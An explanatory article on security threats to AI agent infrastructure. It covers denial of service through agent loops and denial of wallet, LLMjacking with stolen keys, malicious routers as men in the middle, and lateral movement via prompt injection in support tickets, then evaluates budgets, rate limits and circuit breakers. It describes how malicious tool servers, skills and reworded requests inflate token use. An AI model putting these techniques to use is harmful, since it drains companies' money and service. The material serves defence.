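# Denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks and lateral movement against AI agent infrastructure

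## The parts of an agent system and the three attacks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search internal records. Agents run on ordinary servers and exchange messages over ordinary networks, so they are exposed to attacks much older than language models. One is denial of service, which makes a system unavailable or useless to its legitimate users. Another is the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts traffic between two parties who believe they are communicating directly, and reads or changes it. A third is lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first compromised system to others in the same environment.

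Research on agent security has concentrated on the model's inputs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds dealt with inputs, such as malicious text, and only 4.7% dealt with the actions that follow, such as the misuse of tools.

### A support ticket, step by step

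For example, a company that sells software by subscription might use an agent to handle its support tickets. A customer writes that the company charged her twice in March. The support agent has to read the ticket, find her account in the customer database and decide what to do. It cannot issue refunds, so it hands them over to a separate billing agent that can.

The model behind the support agent runs at an outside provider and can only return text, so it never touches the company's systems directly. The software around it, called the harness, sends it requests, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and the support agent works the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model reads the prompt as tokens, the units of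 text that providers bill for, and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. For the double charge, the model might request the ticket, then the customer's payments, then the billing agent, and only then write to the customer.

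A router sits between the harness and the provider, accepting an agent's model requests and forwarding them to one or more providers. A router is easy to add. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's coding agent, the address for model requests is a setting that can point to any service with the same interface.

Tool servers sit on the other side of the harness and offer functions to agents. Most now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. Developers download its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool server may run on the same machine as the agent, elsewhere in the company's network, or in a vendor's cloud that other customers share.

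Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application that contains the harness. It runs clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server offers tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. The host passes these to the model, which picks a tool largely by its description. By design, a server receives only the context it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host. The database server in the example gets a query about one account but does not receive the ticket. The router, by contrast, receives the whole conversation so far with every model request, including whatever the database returned.

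A connection may also need a credential, although MCP makes authorisation optional. Where a remote server requires it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the client attach an access token to every HTTP request. An access token is a credential that lets anyone who presents it use a service, including a thief. The specification limits the damage somewhat by requiring each server to accept only tokens issued for that server and not to pass on any others. Local servers, which talk to the host directly on the same machine, take their credentials from the settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts.

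| Connection | What travels over it | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to ticket system | The ticket | The customer's login, or none |
| Harness to ticket server | Requests for tickets, and their text | Access token for the ticket server |
| Harness to database server | Queries and customer records | Access token for the database server, which itself holds the database password |
| Harness to router | The whole conversation, tool results, the model's replies and tool calls | Key for the router |
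| Router to model provider | The same | Key for the provider, which the router holds |
| Support agent to billing agent | A description of the job and the account | Credential that identifies the support agent |
| Billing agent to payment system | Refund orders | Payment key |

The billing agent has its own harness, loop and connection to a model. Its only information about the customer is what the support agent passes on, unless someone has given it a way to check.

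### What TLS guarantees

All the network connections in the table can run over TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting a connection and proving the server's identity. To open a connection, the two sides exchange values from which both compute the same secret keys. The server presents a certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key to prove it is the server the certificate names. From then on, both sides encrypt everything they send and can detect any changes made in transit.

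The current edition of the standard, Rescorla's *RFC 9846* of July 2026, lists the resulting properties as authentication, confidentiality and integrity, which are meant to hold even against an attacker who completely controls the network. The server must always prove its identity, and the client may also prove its own. When the client does this with a certificate, the arrangement is called mutual TLS.

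These guarantees apply between two endpoints, and a router is an endpoint. It decrypts what the harness sends, then opens a separate TLS connection to the provider, so the router's operator can read every message even if both connections are secure. TLS also doesn't check whether content is safe, so a ticket full of malicious instructions arrives exactly as its author wrote it. Message lengths remain visible unless the endpoints add padding, which can help an observer with traffic analysis, the inference of content from the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets.

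### What each attack violates

Security engineers usually describe harm in terms of confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (nobody can alter it unnoticed) and availability (it works when its users need it). Describing lateral movement also requires a fourth term, authorisation (the rules about who may do what).

Denial of service is an attack on availability. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* covers delaying a service as well as refusing it, and the delay that matters may be milliseconds or hours. Both a flood of connections to the company's ticket form and a handful of tickets that drive the support agent into repeated tool calls until its token allowance is gone would qualify. An attack that aims to run up metered charges until money or quota is gone is called denial of wallet.

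A man in the middle can violate confidentiality, integrity or both. NIST's entry *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)* requires only that the attacker be positioned between two communicating parties and intercept data, alter it, or do both. An attacker between the harness and the database server could copy customer records, and one who altered a tool call could send a refund to the wrong account. A malicious router is in the same position as a hidden interceptor, even though the company chose the router and knows it is there, because the harness has no ordinary way to tell the model's reply from one that the router has rewritten.

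MITRE, a US non-profit whose ATT&CK catalogue classifies attackers' behaviour, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. They may install their own tools or use legitimate credentials, which is harder to notice. The catalogue has an entry for stolen access tokens. An intruder who finds a password on the ticket server and uses it to log in to the database fits the definition.

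The term "lateral movement" fits less well if the intruder only gets the support agent to ask the billing agent for a refund. The intruder has then used a privilege that the rules deny them, without entering or taking control of the billing agent's machine. Shen and colleagues argue that ATT&CK describes events such as file access and network connections and cannot express an attack that works through the meaning of text. Its nearest entry under lateral movement covers malicious code that an attacker plants in shared files. A ticket containing instructions has a similar effect without any code, so it makes sense to judge lateral movement by what new actions an intruder can take as well as by which machines they have entered.

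### Five places to attack from

An outside attacker can be anyone on the internet. They hold no credentials and can't see internal traffic, but they can send enough packets, web requests or tickets to flood the system.

A person on the network path controls something the traffic passes through, such as a Wi-Fi access point or an internet provider's equipment. If both ends use TLS correctly, that person cannot read or alter messages. They can still observe message sizes and timing, and they can delay or cut the connection.

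The operator of an intermediary has far more power, because TLS ends at their machine. The router is the clearest example. A tool server that relays requests to other services is also an intermediary, although it normally receives only part of the conversation.

Other attackers supply content that the agent reads. They use prompt injection, which means planting text in that content that the model treats as instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. The customer in the example, or someone posing as one, could add a line to the ticket asking for other customers' records. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls this the indirect form. The attacker writes neither the user's request nor the standing instructions, and waits for the agent to fetch the planted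 text while it works. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes this kind of attacker as one who controls content but not code, and who cannot change the harness, the tools or the company's policies.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes how researchers showed that the text of a support ticket could lead a coding assistant to expose private database tables. The assistant had direct database access through a tool server, and the coalition blames the exposure on excessive tools and privileges. The demonstration provides little evidence about an agent that can look up only the account of the customer who wrote the ticket.

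The last position is inside the company, on a compromised laptop or server or in an employee's account. From there an attacker can search for stored credentials and reach tool servers that aren't accessible from the internet. A poisoned software package puts its author in this position as soon as the company installs it.

Other papers classify attackers differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, also have five classes: external attackers, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders, and compromised services. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes external attackers, users with limited access, and supply-chain attackers, and records their knowledge, goal, and persistence separately. Neither has a separate class for attackers on the network path. This omission matters for eavesdropping because an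 observer on the path and the operator of a router see very different things.

### Target, vehicle and attacker

An AI agent can play three roles in an attack. It is the target when someone wants to disable it, read its conversations or steal its credentials. It is the vehicle when someone uses its legitimate access to reach something else. It is the attacker when it carries out the intrusion itself, under the direction of whoever runs it, and in this case the victim may not own an agent.

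Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a developer's assistant read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository and then used another tool to take data out of private ones. The assistant was the vehicle, and the private data was the target. The assistant would have been the target if a flood of requests had stalled it. If an intruder had used their own agent to look for weaknesses in the developer's network, that agent would have been the attacker, and tighter permissions on the assistant would not have stopped it.

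Writers who mix up these roles also misread evidence. An experiment in which an agent breaks into a test network measures what intruders can do with agents, not how easily a stranger could hijack the company's support agent.

### How an agent differs from a web service

An ordinary web server handles many requests that take roughly similar amounts of computation, so its operators get a good deal of protection from counting them. With an agent, one support ticket may take two model requests and the next two hundred. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, because each request repeats the history. If every step adds an equal portion of text, a task of 20 model requests sends 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 portions, and a task of 200 requests sends 20,100. Providers can reuse the computation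 for the unchanged part of a prompt, which brings the growth in computation back to roughly linear, but only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical.

Responses also turn into actions. A person reading an altered web page may notice the change, but the harness may run an altered tool call without question. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the model as an untrusted code generator and checking its output before anything executes. In practice, such checks can have gaps. For example, OpenAI's coding agent has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can touch. It covers the agent's own command-line tool but not tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

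Finally, the support agent's one process can use the ticket system, the customer database, the router and the billing agent. Its model chooses when to use each one as it runs, after reading text from strangers. Many web applications also hold several passwords, but their programmers decided in advance when the application would use each one.

Agent systems share many threats with conventional software. Of 34 threats to MCP systems, the Coalition for Secure AI classed 19 as conventional, 8 as known threats that take a different form or grow worse, and 7 as specific to the protocol. It placed man-in-the-middle attacks and denial of wallet in the second group.

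## Denial of service through compute, quota and cost

To answer a ticket, the support agent needs a working web form, a model server with free memory, part of the company's token allowance at the model provider, and money to pay for the tokens. An attacker can use up any one of these while the others remain available, and who is harmed depends on which one runs out.

### Four resources that run out

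The oldest form of denial of service is flooding an endpoint, which is an address where a service accepts requests, such as the ticket form or a tool server. The attacker sends more traffic than the machines behind the endpoint can accept, until bandwidth, open connections or server processes run out. This works even if the model never reads any of the traffic. Everyone who uses the endpoint is affected, including customers trying to file a ticket.

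An attacker can also saturate or crash an inference server, the machine that runs the model. While the model works on a prompt, the server stores intermediate results for every token in its graphics processors' memory, in what is called the key-value cache. Long prompts and responses fill that memory, and other requests then have to wait. This affects the provider's other customers if the model is hosted, or the company's own staff and agents if the company runs the model itself. Flaws in the software around the model can also let attackers exhaust resources. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated testing tool called AgentDoS found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

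A provider quota limits how many tokens or requests one account may use in a given period. An attacker who exhausts it harms the account's other users, while the provider keeps serving other accounts. If a company's support and coding agents share one account, a burst of strange support tickets can use up the quota and leave the developers without a coding assistant.

A denial-of-wallet attack drains the money of whoever pays for the agent. Zhang and colleagues trace the term to a 2021 paper on serverless computing, in which a cloud provider charges for each run of a program. The large bill leads to a loss of service only if a spending limit stops the agent, the provider suspends the account, or the company can't afford the agent and switches it off. A company with no spending limit may therefore get a huge bill but no outage, while a tight limit may keep the bill small but cause an outage.

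OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers these attacks under "Unbounded Consumption", which means excessive or malicious use of a model. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* describes the 2025 entry, which ranked tenth and included denial of service, denial of wallet and theft of intellectual property. OWASP (2026) published a new edition on August 3, 2026. SC Media reports that Unbounded Consumption is now sixth, behind prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The ranks partly reflect opinion. Invicti, a security vendor, notes that practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, although it ranked near the top by recorded incidents.

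### Stolen keys

The simplest way to spend a company's tokens is to steal a key to its account. In May 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig described attackers who had taken cloud credentials from a vulnerable web server and used them to reach hosted models, a practice the researchers named LLMjacking. The attackers' script could check credentials for ten AI services, and the evidence suggested that they meant to sell the access while the account's owner paid for its use.

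Sysdig estimated the worst-case cost from the price and quota of Claude 2, then a current model. The quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, and the average of the input and output prices was $0.016 per thousand tokens, which comes to $8 a minute or $11,520 a day. An attacker who used the full quota in four cloud regions at once would cost the victim $46,080 a day. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) calls this figure a modelled worst case, so it is not any victim's actual bill. Sysdig also pointed out that an attacker who reaches the quota locks the victim out of its own models. One stolen key can therefore cause both denial of wallet and quota exhaustion.

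In a case from May 2026, CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, counted nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second. According to Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, the attacker held a long-term access key that did not at first allow access to the models, so they obtained temporary credentials and raised their own permissions. Many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's customers. The burst ended when throttling, a limit on the rate of requests, took effect. CrowdStrike did not report the final bill.

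CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which the attacker deliberately drives up the victim's bill. Cost harvesting is denial of wallet in the strict sense, whereas a reseller wants the account to keep working for as long as possible and causes the victim's loss as a side effect. CrowdStrike sorted the attacks it saw between July 2025 and June 2026 by the techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Techniques that cause direct damage made up 8% of the total, and cost harvesting was the most common of them. These are shares of observed techniques, so they don't show how many companies lost money. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) lists charges, exhausted quotas and disruption among the harms, even where the attacker takes no company data.

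A company that runs its own model can lose computing time and electricity if strangers use its server, and legitimate requests may slow down. Ollama, a popular program for serving models on local hardware, requires no credentials by default, according to Clark. Researchers have catalogued about 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Strangers can use them without a quota, and their use generates no invoice.

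Routers hold provider keys as well, and a dishonest operator can steal them, a risk that belongs with the other dangers of model routers.

### Why loops are expensive

An attacker without an API key can still use the company's tokens by making its agent work longer. The harness resends the whole conversation with every model request, so each turn costs more than the one before.

Suppose the first request contains p tokens, and each turn adds r tokens through the tool call and its result. The provider bills p input tokens for the first turn, p + r for the second, and p + (n − 1)r for turn n. The total over n turns is:

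np + r(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = np + rn(n − 1)/2

With p = 5,000 and r = 2,000, ten turns use 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 input tokens. A hundred turns use 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million, about 74 times as many. The two terms are equal at six turns, and after that most of the input tokens go to rereading the agent's own history. Under the quota in Sysdig's calculation, the hundred-turn task would use up the account's entire allowance in one region for almost 21 minutes. Output tokens are additional and usually cost more than input tokens, three times as much in the case of Claude 2.

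A padded tool result therefore adds the most input tokens when it arrives early. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a short document-retrieval task on a model served as GPT-5.5. When they added 400 tokens of padding to only the first tool result, the next three model requests contained 404, 407 and 404 more input tokens than in a normal session, even though the later tool results had no padding. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agent finished the task correctly in both sessions. The test had only eight sessions in all, but the effect matched the formula.

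Prompt caching, the reuse of computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, also reduces the price of this repetition, because providers charge less for cached tokens. If every repeated token comes from the cache, only p + r(n − 1) tokens cost the full price. In the hundred-turn example, that is 203,000 of the 10.4 million tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the task costs as much as 1.22 million uncached tokens, a saving of 88%.

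Even with caching, the bill grows faster than the number of turns, because the provider still charges for each cached token and the number of cached tokens grows with the square of that number. At the same discount, going from one hundred turns to two hundred makes the task about 3.6 times as expensive. Caching reduces how much each turn adds to the bill, but an attacker can compensate by adding turns.

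### How an attacker lengthens the loop

Whoever controls a tool can withhold its answer until the agent has done enough pointless work. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers that do this over MCP. The attacker keeps the functions' names and real output and changes only text that the model reads, such as argument descriptions and progress messages. When the agent calls the tool, the server replies that the procedure has several stages and that each call must include a long sequence of values, whose only purpose is to make the model write it out. If the model abbreviates the sequence, the server asks for a correct version. The server returns the real result after the last stage.

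Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to improve the wording of the server's text. A model made small edits, and the search kept the versions that produced long runs and correct answers. On one set of tasks with Qwen-3-32B, a handwritten version of the attack worked in 51% of runs and made the model produce 37,425 tokens on average. The optimised version raised these figures to 81% and 65,273 tokens.

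*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) implements the same scheme in OpenClaw, a working open-source personal assistant. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions that often come with scripts. The malicious skill presents the scheme's stages as a check that a data provider requires before it releases anything. A user could install such a skill from a public registry, and the attacker would need no access to the user's model account. Even idle skills add tokens to every request, because OpenClaw's harness includes the instructions of every enabled skill.

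The attacker in *Persistent Billable State* needs no new tool. Zhang and colleagues assume that the company has already connected a remote service and that someone has gained control of what it returns. The name, description and arguments of the tool normally stay the same. A search result might contain a page of plausible padding and a note that more matches follow on the next page. They tested six versions:

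- constant padding with a prompt to continue
- padding whose format and length change, to defeat filters that look for repetition
- results that send the agent round several tools on the same server, which also required changes to the tools' descriptions
- small results that grow once the session looks established
- requests for long written analyses, which push up output instead of input
- results that grow on a schedule and report that confidence is still too low to stop

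*Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a method that only rewords the request, so a customer who controls no tools can still try it. One model rewrites a question so that it means the same but seems to need more steps, a second model criticises the attempt, and a third turns successful attempts into general rewriting rules. The attacker prepares these rules in advance on a few sample questions, and each attack then takes a single rewrite. For the support agent, the attack would be a real complaint in unusually roundabout wording.

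### What the multiples measure

The studies report very different figures, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Setting | Reported increase | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Six models in a simulator, 464 queries | 65 to 658 times the normal output tokens | Long loop and correct answer in 76% to 96% of runs; normal success 84% to 100% |
| Dong and Lu | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 2.7 to 16.4 times the normal input tokens | Expected result in eight of nine combinations of model and attack strength |
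| Li and Wang | Six models, 12 tools, four agent frameworks, 13 datasets | 0.9 to 3.6 extra tool calls on average | Accuracy between 0.9 points higher and 2.6 points lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six model families, 243 runs | Total input up to 14,293 times the first request | The attack does not depend on a correct answer |

An amplification factor divides the resources a task uses under attack by what the same task uses normally, so the 658-fold figure depends heavily on the normal run. Mistral Large went from 87 output tokens to 57,255. Seed-32B, on the other set of tasks, went from 1,298 to 85,037, which is only a 65-fold increase but about 50% more tokens than Mistral Large used under attack. Across all models, the totals under attack were between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, so most of the variation in amplification comes from differences in how many tokens the models used normally.

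The multiples are lower in OpenClaw because a normal request already takes between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, as the harness sends lengthy standing instructions, and because the agents could run code. DeepSeek soon wrote a script to produce the required sequence, and Gemini did so after writing some of it out directly. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, but its input still rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697 because the agent had to go through every stage and reread the growing history. At list prices, the cost of one request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents for Gemini and from 19 cents to $1.01 for Claude. Dong and Lu treat these figures as upper bounds. They compare the attack with similar ordinary requests, so the ratios measure the departure from normal usage more than the effect of the skill alone.

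Their breakdown of cached and uncached tokens allows an estimate of how a discount would affect these costs. If cached tokens were billed at a tenth of the price, Claude's increase in input cost would fall from 5.1 times to about 3.1, and DeepSeek's from 2.9 to about 2.3. Gemini's would stay at 16.4, because cached tokens made up 91% of its input in both the normal and the attacked runs.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 14,293 is the number of input tokens in the whole session divided by the number in its first request, so it is not an amplification factor in this sense. Ordinary sessions also score well above one on this measure. The harmless ten-turn task in the example above would score 28, and the hundred-turn task 2,080. Their dollar figures are easier to interpret. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, against $0.025 for the most expensive normal one, although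 the normal sessions performed a different task. Of the 69 attacked sessions with a price, 51 cost more than ten cents.

In a matched comparison where attacked and normal sessions both had four turns, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as normal. Padding alone did little over so few turns, and the large bills came from agents that kept running for more turns. On Llama-3.3-70B, the version with constant padding ended within two turns in all nine runs and scored 22.6 on average. The version that started small and grew later scored 386, so an attacker gains more from seeming useful for a long time than from sending a huge result at once.

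Deleting old tool results can reduce session costs, but the text that an attacker inflates may also contain facts that the agent needs. In a separate experiment with two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full history raised the average session cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or summarising it. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents whose history had been deleted succeeded only 2 times out of 12 with each provider, while those with summaries succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 with the other.

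*Sponge Tool Attack* has the weakest effect and requires the least from the attacker. Li and Wang count extra tool calls but don't report how many times higher token use or spending was. An extra call may use few resources, or it may start a long web search. The share of tasks that reached the agent's limit of 15 tool calls rose by 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 2 to 24 points when the limit was 40. The averages therefore include a minority of runs that reached the limit.

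Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect on other users. They ran up to 25 queries at a time on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. The key-value cache, which normally stayed below 1% full, reached 35% to 74% under attack. An unrelated workload on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed, and in the worst case fell from 5,093 tokens per second to 1,738. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. The same malicious tool would thus increase the bill of a company that rents its model, or saturate the server of one that runs its own. The experiment used a simulated agent with prepared tool outputs and simple tasks that needed only one tool, so a production system could behave quite differently.

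### Correct answers and capped responses

Companies commonly judge an agent by its results. If the support agent finds the double charge and the customer gets her money back, an outcome test passes, even if the agent wasted resources on the way to the answer. In the attack on tool servers, the final payload is genuine, so checking it more carefully would not help. The intermediate text doesn't look dangerous either, because it contains no request to steal data or harm anyone, only tedious steps that the tool seems to require.

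Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the agent both entered the long loop and answered correctly. For one model the rate was 76%, compared with a normal success rate of 95%. The runs that didn't count may include correct answers from agents that never entered the loop, as well as wrong answers, so these rates don't measure accuracy under attack. Still, in most runs the agent wasted many tokens and answered correctly.

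People may still notice the delay. In one of Dong and Lu's tests, a successful attack on Gemini took nine more model requests and 56 more seconds than the normal run. Whether anyone sees this depends on the interface. A chat window may list every tool call, a terminal may show only a short progress message, and a scheduled task may run with nobody watching. An attack can also be expensive when the agent gives a wrong answer. The most expensive combination in the study was Claude at the highest attack strength, where it filled its context window, the harness had to compress the conversation, and the agent never returned the expected result.

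Limiting each response to M tokens works against older attacks that make a model write one overlong reply, because such an attack can produce at most M output tokens. But an agent that makes n model requests can produce up to n × M. In *Beyond Max Tokens* the limit was 16,384 tokens. Six responses of that length allow 98,304 tokens, more than the highest average in the study, so an attack can stay within the limit at every step. An older single-response attack reached at most about 13,000 tokens on the same tasks.

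The limit also doesn't restrict input tokens. Gemini's most expensive result in OpenClaw used more than 200,000 input tokens but only 1,273 output tokens across the whole task, few enough to pass almost any output cap. To control the total, the harness has to count tokens across the whole session and use budgets and circuit breakers to stop an agent once it has spent too much.

### A loop without an attacker

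Suppose the customer database is down for maintenance, and its tool server answers each query with an accurate error message that suggests trying again later. The support agent retries immediately and keeps doing so for 200 turns. If each failed attempt adds 300 tokens to a starting prompt of 5,000, the formula gives almost 7 million input tokens. The customer gets no answer, and other agents on the account may be blocked if this usage reaches the account's quota.

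The effect is a denial of service, because legitimate users can't get what they need. It isn't a denial-of-wallet attack, because nobody meant to run up the charges, but the agent's logs may not reveal intent. Zhou and colleagues' malicious servers also use error messages to prompt a corrected attempt. Prompt Security, a vendor, lists endless retries of a failing tool call among the behaviours that attackers may try to provoke. Agents also overrun without an attacker. Li and Wang found that some tasks reached the tool-call limit before any rewriting, and excluded those tasks from their results.

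If someone floods the database server to cause those errors, the incident becomes an attack on an endpoint, and the agent's retries add a bill and put more load on the server. If the attacker only wanted to take the database offline and didn't know about the agent, the bill is an accidental result of a deliberate attack. The agent behaves the same way in all of these cases, so its operator has to examine the tool server and the traffic reaching it to find the cause. The operator can stop the loop before finding the cause.

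## Spending limits and guardrails under attack

Each of the support agent's requests passes through several controls, some before it reaches a model and others while the task runs. Every control stops certain forms of denial of service but can also cut off legitimate work.

### Authentication and token-based rate limits

The first defense is to require authentication, so that a model server or tool server rejects requests from strangers trying to use it for free before the model does any work. Authentication doesn't stop someone with a stolen key, or a logged-in customer whose ticket sends the agent into a loop. Requiring a login on a ticket form also blocks customers who are writing because they can't log in.

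Rate limits enforce a provider's quota. A count of requests is a poor measure of an agent's usage, so Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. The lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens per minute. An agent would reach the token limit after 400 requests the size of the first one in the earlier example (5,000 tokens), or after about ten the size of those at the end of the hundred-turn loop (203,000 tokens).

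Token limits slow down a thief with a stolen key and keep one account from saturating a shared server. They are weaker against long loops, because Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the prompt cache toward the limit. If the cache holds all of the repeated history, the hundred-turn task counts as 203,000 tokens instead of 10.4 million. Honest customers run into the same limits when a real billing error brings in a thousand tickets at once. A company can at least protect its other agents by putting each one in a separate workspace with its own, lower limit.

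Monthly spending caps limit the losses from denial of wallet. The cap on Anthropic's Start tier is $500, and an account that reaches it can't make requests until the first of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. A thief who spent $32 a minute, the rate in Sysdig's worst-case estimate for four cloud regions, would reach the cap in about 16 minutes. The customer would lose no more than $500 but could be without its agents for weeks.

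### Limits within one task

A cap on turns or tool calls ends both deliberate and accidental loops, but it's hard to choose the number. Zhang and colleagues tried a cap of five consecutive turns with tool calls, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows they ran, which needed 8 to 12 steps. A cap of 100 would have let those workflows finish, but also the 10.4-million-token loop. A revised rule, which enforced the cap only when the conversation was also growing unusually fast, interrupted none of the 60. They designed the rule on those same workflows, so it may do worse on others.

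A task budget limits the total tokens or money that one task may use, whether over many short turns or a few long ones. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed overruns across 21 agent frameworks. The cases come from public bug reports, so they don't show how common overruns are. Many tools that track spending detect an overrun only after the agent has paid for the call.

Anthropic offers two kinds of budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory one, in which the model sees a countdown and paces itself but can overrun. The countdown covers only new text, so the hundred-turn task would lower it by roughly 200,000 tokens while the provider billed for 10.4 million. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced one that covers a whole session, including any subagents, and pauses it with its files and conversation intact when spending reaches the cap. In the demonstration,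 an agent with a 10-cent cap stopped at 12 cents because the platform checks the total between requests and lets the last one finish. The agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing. After the developer raised the cap to $5, it completed the job for $1.83.

Such budgets are often optional. Docker's *Budget* documents a system for running agents in which runs have no ceiling unless a developer sets one. The counters also reset to zero when the server restarts, even if the agent resumes an old conversation.

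A budget can fail when several agents share it. If two subagents check the balance before either has paid, both may find enough money and together overspend. When Khan reproduced this error, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the shared balance correctly, including one with an ordinary lock, never exceeded the budget.

A limit on the size of tool output keeps padding out of the history, where every later request would repeat it, but it may also cut off a long contract or log file partway through. Tool servers rarely provide safeguards of their own. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found any safeguard against runaway use in only 17, and a limit on cost in one. The maintainers of MCP's Python library told them that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model's context.

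### Timeouts, circuit breakers and fallback

A timeout ends a tool call that takes too long, so a server that hangs can't hold up the agent indefinitely. It also ends slow but legitimate searches. After a timeout, the harness can either retry the call or give up. A limit of three retries would have ended the support agent's 200-turn loop against the offline database almost immediately. Retrying a refund is riskier because the payment system may have completed it just before the timeout. The harness should check the account first.

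A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service after repeated failures, or once spending passes a threshold. Unlike a retry limit, which applies to one call, a breaker can cover every task. If the database is down, the first few tickets trip the breaker and later ones don't try to reach the database. After a pause, the harness lets a test call through. But an attacker who can cause a few errors can trip the breaker and switch off a working tool for everyone.

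Fallback to another provider keeps the agent running when the first provider fails or its quota runs out. It worsens a denial-of-wallet attack, though, because the loop can run up charges on a second account unless one budget covers both. The switch can also fail if the second provider limits sudden growth in traffic. Anthropic, for example, applies a "ramp limit", which refuses traffic that grows much faster than the account's recent peak, even below the normal rate limits. A company that suddenly moves all its agents to a little-used account could hit that limit and have legitimate requests refused along with the attacker's.

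### Two tests of combined limits

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues combined four controls in the harness: limits on prompt size, prompt growth from one turn to the next, the number of turns and tool calls, and total cost. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks, the controls stopped all of them at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The growth limit usually acted first. At the moderate setting, it stops the agent if the prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one turn, or by more than three times its original size. It interrupted only 2 of 1,050 legitimate runs.

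Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so Zhang and colleagues also built seven sequences around the thresholds. One grew by 9,999 tokens per turn to stay just under the growth limit, but it triggered the limit on prompt size on the third turn. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105 before it stopped, so an attacker who knew the rules could still waste about ten cents per session.

Legitimate tasks fared worse. With only a fixed $0.10 cost limit active, the agent finished 13 of 24 workflows. Nine others hit the limit after completing nine of their ten milestones, so the company would have paid for almost all of the work and received nothing. With a staged budget, which released more money as the harness verified progress, the agent finished 22. That budget could rise to $0.16, however, so the extra money may explain the improvement.

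Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, added a way to recover from an interruption. Their system works in four steps:

1. A trusted host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks, which the agent cannot change. It marks a subtask as complete only after checking the business records itself.
2. Each subtask receives one allowance of tokens, based on what normal runs needed. Restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it.
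3. A gateway reserves tokens before every model request and settles the account afterwards.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or stops making progress, the host freezes it and may resume it from the last verified state. All recoveries share a separate pool, which holds 10% of the task's total cap and allows three attempts.

The reservation covers the prompt plus the longest permitted reply. For a 5,000-token prompt and a 16,000-token maximum reply, the gateway reserves 21,000 tokens. If the reply uses only 300, the gateway counts 5,300 against the cap and releases the other 15,700. No call can use more than its reservation, and the gateway refuses reservations that would exceed the cap, so total use stays within it. This holds only if the provider enforces the maximum reply length, and Khan warns that some reasoning models bill for hidden tokens beyond it. Large reservations can also block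 a legitimate task that still has tokens left.

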